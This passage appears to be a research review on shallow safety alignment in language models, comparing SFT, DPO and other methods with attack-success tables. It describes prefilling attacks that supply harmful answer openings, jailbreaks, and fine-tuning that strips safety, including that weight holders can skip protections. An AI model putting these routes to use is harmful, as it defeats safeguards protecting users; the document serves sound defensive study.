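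To find out whether training changes anything further on, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base version at every position $k$ of a harmful answer. Both models read the same request $x$ and the same earlier tokens $y_{<k}$, and the group calculated the KL divergence between their predictions for the next token:

$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

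Suppose the base model gives the next harmful token a probability of 90% and the chat model gives it 10%. If we treat all other tokens as one alternative, the divergence between the two models is about 1.76. The measured divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so a chat model that has started a harmful answer continues it much as the base model would. The group calls this shallow safety alignment.

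Attackers can exploit this by supplying the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

These measurements compare a base model with a finished chat model, so they can't show which training stage changed which tokens. In addition, Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with SFT and reinforcement learning, not DPO.

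### Why the second step may add little

If SFT and DPO both change how a model opens its answer, their gains can combine well in an ordinary test and still disappear under attack. In this invented example, a model that has begun a harmful answer has a 90% chance of completing it, regardless of its training.

| Training | Chance of a harmful opening | Harmful answers, ordinary test | Harmful answers, opening supplied |
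|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 36% | 90% |
| SFT | 10% | 9% | 90% |
| DPO | 20% | 18% | 90% |
| Both | 5% | 4.5% | 90% |

In the ordinary test, DPO halves the rate of harmful answers with or without SFT. When an attacker supplies the opening of a harmful answer, neither method helps. DPO would help if it also lowered the chance that the model continues such an answer, for example from 90% to 30%.

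DPO can train a model against the later tokens of a harmful answer, because the rejected answer in a preference pair may be a complete harmful answer.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that DPO nevertheless stays shallow. Once an answer is under way, a base model is often confident about how it continues, whether the answer is a refusal or harmful. Training has little effect on tokens the model is nearly certain about. If a token has probability $p$, its log-probability changes with its raw score at a rate of $1-p$, which is 0.99 for an opening token at 1% but 0.01 for a later token at 99%. Assuming the model is confident in this way, they prove that both SFT and DPO mostly change the early tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow alignment to weak training signals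 at later positions.

The theorem assumes that later tokens are nearly certain, but those that Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama models had probabilities closer to 0.5. At a probability of 0.5, the rate is still 0.5, about half the rate for a rare opening token, and a long answer has many later tokens. The proof also assumes that each method starts from the base model, so it doesn't cover DPO after SFT, when refusals are already likely.

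Lyu and colleagues tested more directly whether extra training of the same kind is redundant. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already had safety training, one of three kinds of extra SFT. They then placed 50 tokens of harmful text either at the start of the model's answer or partway through a refusal. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Extra SFT data | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
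|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied points | 11.0% | 3.4% |

Training on more plain refusals left the model highly vulnerable to both attacks. SFT on the other two datasets made it much safer. The choice of examples therefore seems to matter more here than adding another training method. The second row shows that learning to recover from a bad opening doesn't fully protect the rest of the answer.

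Qi and colleagues had earlier obtained a similar gain by training on 256 safety examples in which a refusal often followed the start of a harmful answer. The success rate of attacks that supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. General quality fell only slightly, with the win rate against an older model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Dual-objective training uses the same kind of example in a combined loss.

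### Evidence that safety can go deeper

DPO does not have to be shallow. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted preference pairs from easy to hard and trained on them in three stages, using the model from each stage as the reference for the next. They started with three models whose safety training others had removed, and compared the results with those of ordinary DPO on the same pairs.

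Kumar and colleagues found that staged training lowered the average success rate of five jailbreaks by 16.5 percentage points more than ordinary DPO did, while over-refusal stayed near zero. The effects of staged training also extended beyond the first few tokens. Extra training doesn't explain the gain, because staged training used the same number of steps as ordinary DPO for two of the models and fewer for the third. A later preference stage can therefore add robustness to an earlier one, although this experiment didn't include safety SFT.

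DPO can also make models already trained to follow instructions much more resistant to jailbreaks. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, ran it on two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The average success rate fell from 41.1% to 2.7% for one jailbreak and from 28.8% to 1.7% for another, while over-refusal rose from 20.5% to 27.7%. Both jailbreaks work through the user's prompt, so the model still chooses how its reply begins, and DPO could have stopped them by making refusal openings more likely. The results therefore don't show whether DPO changed anything beyond the start of the reply.

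Training a model to reason about a request also spreads the changes over more tokens. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports that its reasoning-trained model has a high KL divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and answer on safety prompts, and a low one on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. The divergence between the model before and after safety training is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

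A high divergence shows that training changed the later tokens, but not that the model would abandon a harmful answer. A new reasoning format could also raise the divergence, so attack tests are better evidence of how deep the safety training goes.

A model may already have some of what it needs to refuse partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state distinguishes harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The distinction is clearest when software inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the ordinary text of the answer. So a model can represent an answer as harmful and still continue it.

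### Safety on unfamiliar prompts

Safety can also fail on direct requests that differ from the training data. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a student workshop paper from the EACL computational linguistics conference, compared SFT with four preference methods: DPO, KTO, ORPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

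The group first used SFT to train LLaMA-7B on general instructions without safety data, then applied each of the four preference methods to a copy of that model, using a mixture of general and safety preferences. The familiar test prompts came from the same collection as the safety training data, and the unfamiliar ones came from two others, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor.

The table gives the share of harmful prompts that received harmful answers, then the drop in the safety score from familiar to unfamiliar prompts. The temperature was 0.1.

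| Training | Familiar | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor | Drop in score, BeaverTails | Drop in score, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% | 27.1 | 48.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% | 9.2 | −4.6 |
| SFT, then KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% | 17.7 | 21.0 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% | 20.9 | 27.5 |

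DPO and PPO held up best. PPO's negative drop means it scored higher on DataAdvisor than on the familiar prompts. The safety score understates the other methods' failures because it averages two measures of harm with one of over-refusal, which was close to zero throughout. A model that answered every harmful prompt but never refused a harmless one would still score 33 out of 100.

The methods ranked differently with Qwen2, which Janiak and colleagues tested at a temperature of 1.0 and without PPO. KTO had the smallest drops, 15.0 points on BeaverTails and 13.7 on DataAdvisor. DPO lost 35.6 and 33.6 points, ORPO 24.9 and 36.3, and SFT alone 42.3 and 63.7. They suggest that ORPO's built-in SFT loss may explain its weak results with LLaMA, but with Qwen2 ORPO lost less than DPO on BeaverTails.

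In both models, safety carried over better after preference training than after general SFT alone. This is unsurprising, since only the preference stage included safety data. The comparison doesn't show whether DPO would add as much after SFT on safety examples, or how any of the methods would do without SFT.

### What later fine-tuning does to safety

Companies often fine-tune finished chat models, which can undo their safety training even when the new data contains no harmful examples. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with models that SFT or DPO had brought to an attack success rate near zero. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the rate to as much as 85.7%. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered a science-trained model's accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

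Random examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most, or least, with safety training, so the damage did not come from a few unusual examples. The model could also still recognise harmful requests. When Guo and colleagues examined its layers just before the first token, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew stronger. Supplying a fixed refusal-style opening cut attack success by 50% without any change to the weights.

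This fits the account of shallow alignment, in which much of a model's safety depends on the first few tokens of its response. Qi and colleagues tested this account by penalising changes to the first five tokens during later fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, attack success rose from 1.5% to 23.4% with ordinary SFT but only to 3.2% with the penalty, and the summaries were nearly as good. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate was 88.9% without the penalty and 4.6% with it. However, the penalty protects a model only if whoever fine-tunes it chooses to apply the penalty.

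Later fine-tuning does not always cause large safety losses. Taraghi and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on harmless conversations using four parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA, and analysed 235 of the resulting models. Safety scores fell by an average of 2.58 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant. Of the four original models, only Gemma showed a significant average decline.

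Results varied widely around that small average. LoRA and IA3, which trains small scaling vectors inside the model, usually did little harm to safety and often improved it. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which train vectors that accompany the prompt, more often reduced it. Safety also fell significantly in four of 11 harm categories: child abuse content, fraud, adult content and privacy violations.

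Training data and method may partly explain why these results differ from those of Guo and colleagues, who also found that LoRA limited the early damage, though less well with more data. The starting models differed too. Llama 3, which Meta had safety-tuned with both SFT and DPO, began with a score of 93.9 and was comparatively stable. Mistral, which had no specific safety training, began at 55.2 and varied most. Because the four models differ in so many ways, we can't conclude that combining SFT and DPO made Llama more durable.

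Taraghi and colleagues also compared SFT and DPO as methods of later fine-tuning. Their average effects on safety differed by less than 2 points, but results varied much less with DPO (a standard deviation of 3.5 points, against 9.9 for SFT). DPO may therefore be the more predictable way to adapt a model, at least with harmless preference data.

### How much of DPO's gain remains?

Guan and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether an added DPO stage still helps after later fine-tuning. They took their models with and without the added stage and fine-tuned them all on the same general instructions. The table gives averages over the three models.

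| Measure | Extra DPO | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak, attack success | No | 41.1% | 73.5% |
| First jailbreak, attack success | Yes | 2.7% | 43.6% |
| Second jailbreak, attack success | No | 28.8% | 39.4% |
| Second jailbreak, attack success | Yes | 1.7% | 14.9% |
| Over-refusal | No | 20.5% | 16.9% |
| Over-refusal | Yes | 27.7% | 17.5% |

Most of the gain from DPO survived later fine-tuning when measured in percentage points. Its advantage shrank from 38.4 to 29.9 points on the first jailbreak and from 27.1 to 24.5 on the second. The proportional loss was much larger. Before the later fine-tuning, DPO prevented 93% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded with the first jailbreak and 94% with the second. Afterwards, it prevented only 41% and 62%.

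The extra over-refusal almost disappeared, so the fine-tuned DPO models still had a better balance than the models without DPO. But an attack success rate of 43.6% is hardly safe, and it is slightly higher than the original models' rate before any fine-tuning.

A separate safeguard can recover some of the safety that later fine-tuning removes. Guan and colleagues trained a small detector to read a model's internal state and block answers it classed as harmful. In the larger Qwen model with DPO, this lowered average jailbreak success after later fine-tuning from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in over-refusal.

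Reinforcement learning may also make good behaviour more durable. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) rewarded a model for broadly beneficial traits, then fine-tuned it on harmful data. Its score on a misalignment test worsened by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the model before reinforcement learning. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. The comparison model had less training, so the benefit may not come from rewarding those traits.

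### Reflection learned during pretraining

Training before SFT can affect how well a model's safety lasts. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the model trained on safety-related text late in pretraining refused less often after SFT than the one trained on ordinary web text. However, its refusal rate fell less during DPO and ended higher.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to self-reflection. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, splits the pretraining text into short passages. A small classifier labels each passage "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category, and the label is added to the text, which ends if the label is unsafe. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text, then ran SFT on answers with the same kind of labels. When the model answers a user, it labels its own text at regular intervals and stops if it labels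 the text unsafe.

For comparison, they trained a second model on these verdicts only during SFT. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly erased reflection in the model that had learned it only during SFT, but reflection lasted longer in the model that had learned it during both pretraining and SFT.

The model with both phases also recognised harm better, catching 91.2% of unsafe answers compared with 80.4% for the other model, although slightly more of its warnings were false. Its advantage may come from having seen far more verdicts rather than from learning to reflect early. A fairer test would give both models the same number of verdicts at different times. The experiment had no DPO stage, so it doesn't show whether preference training would strengthen or weaken the habit of reflecting.

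The protection also depended on two measures that only a company controlling the model can enforce, because anyone who can download the weights can leave them out. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original SFT examples into the new fine-tuning data, and they made every answer begin with the marker that opens a verdict. Without these measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.
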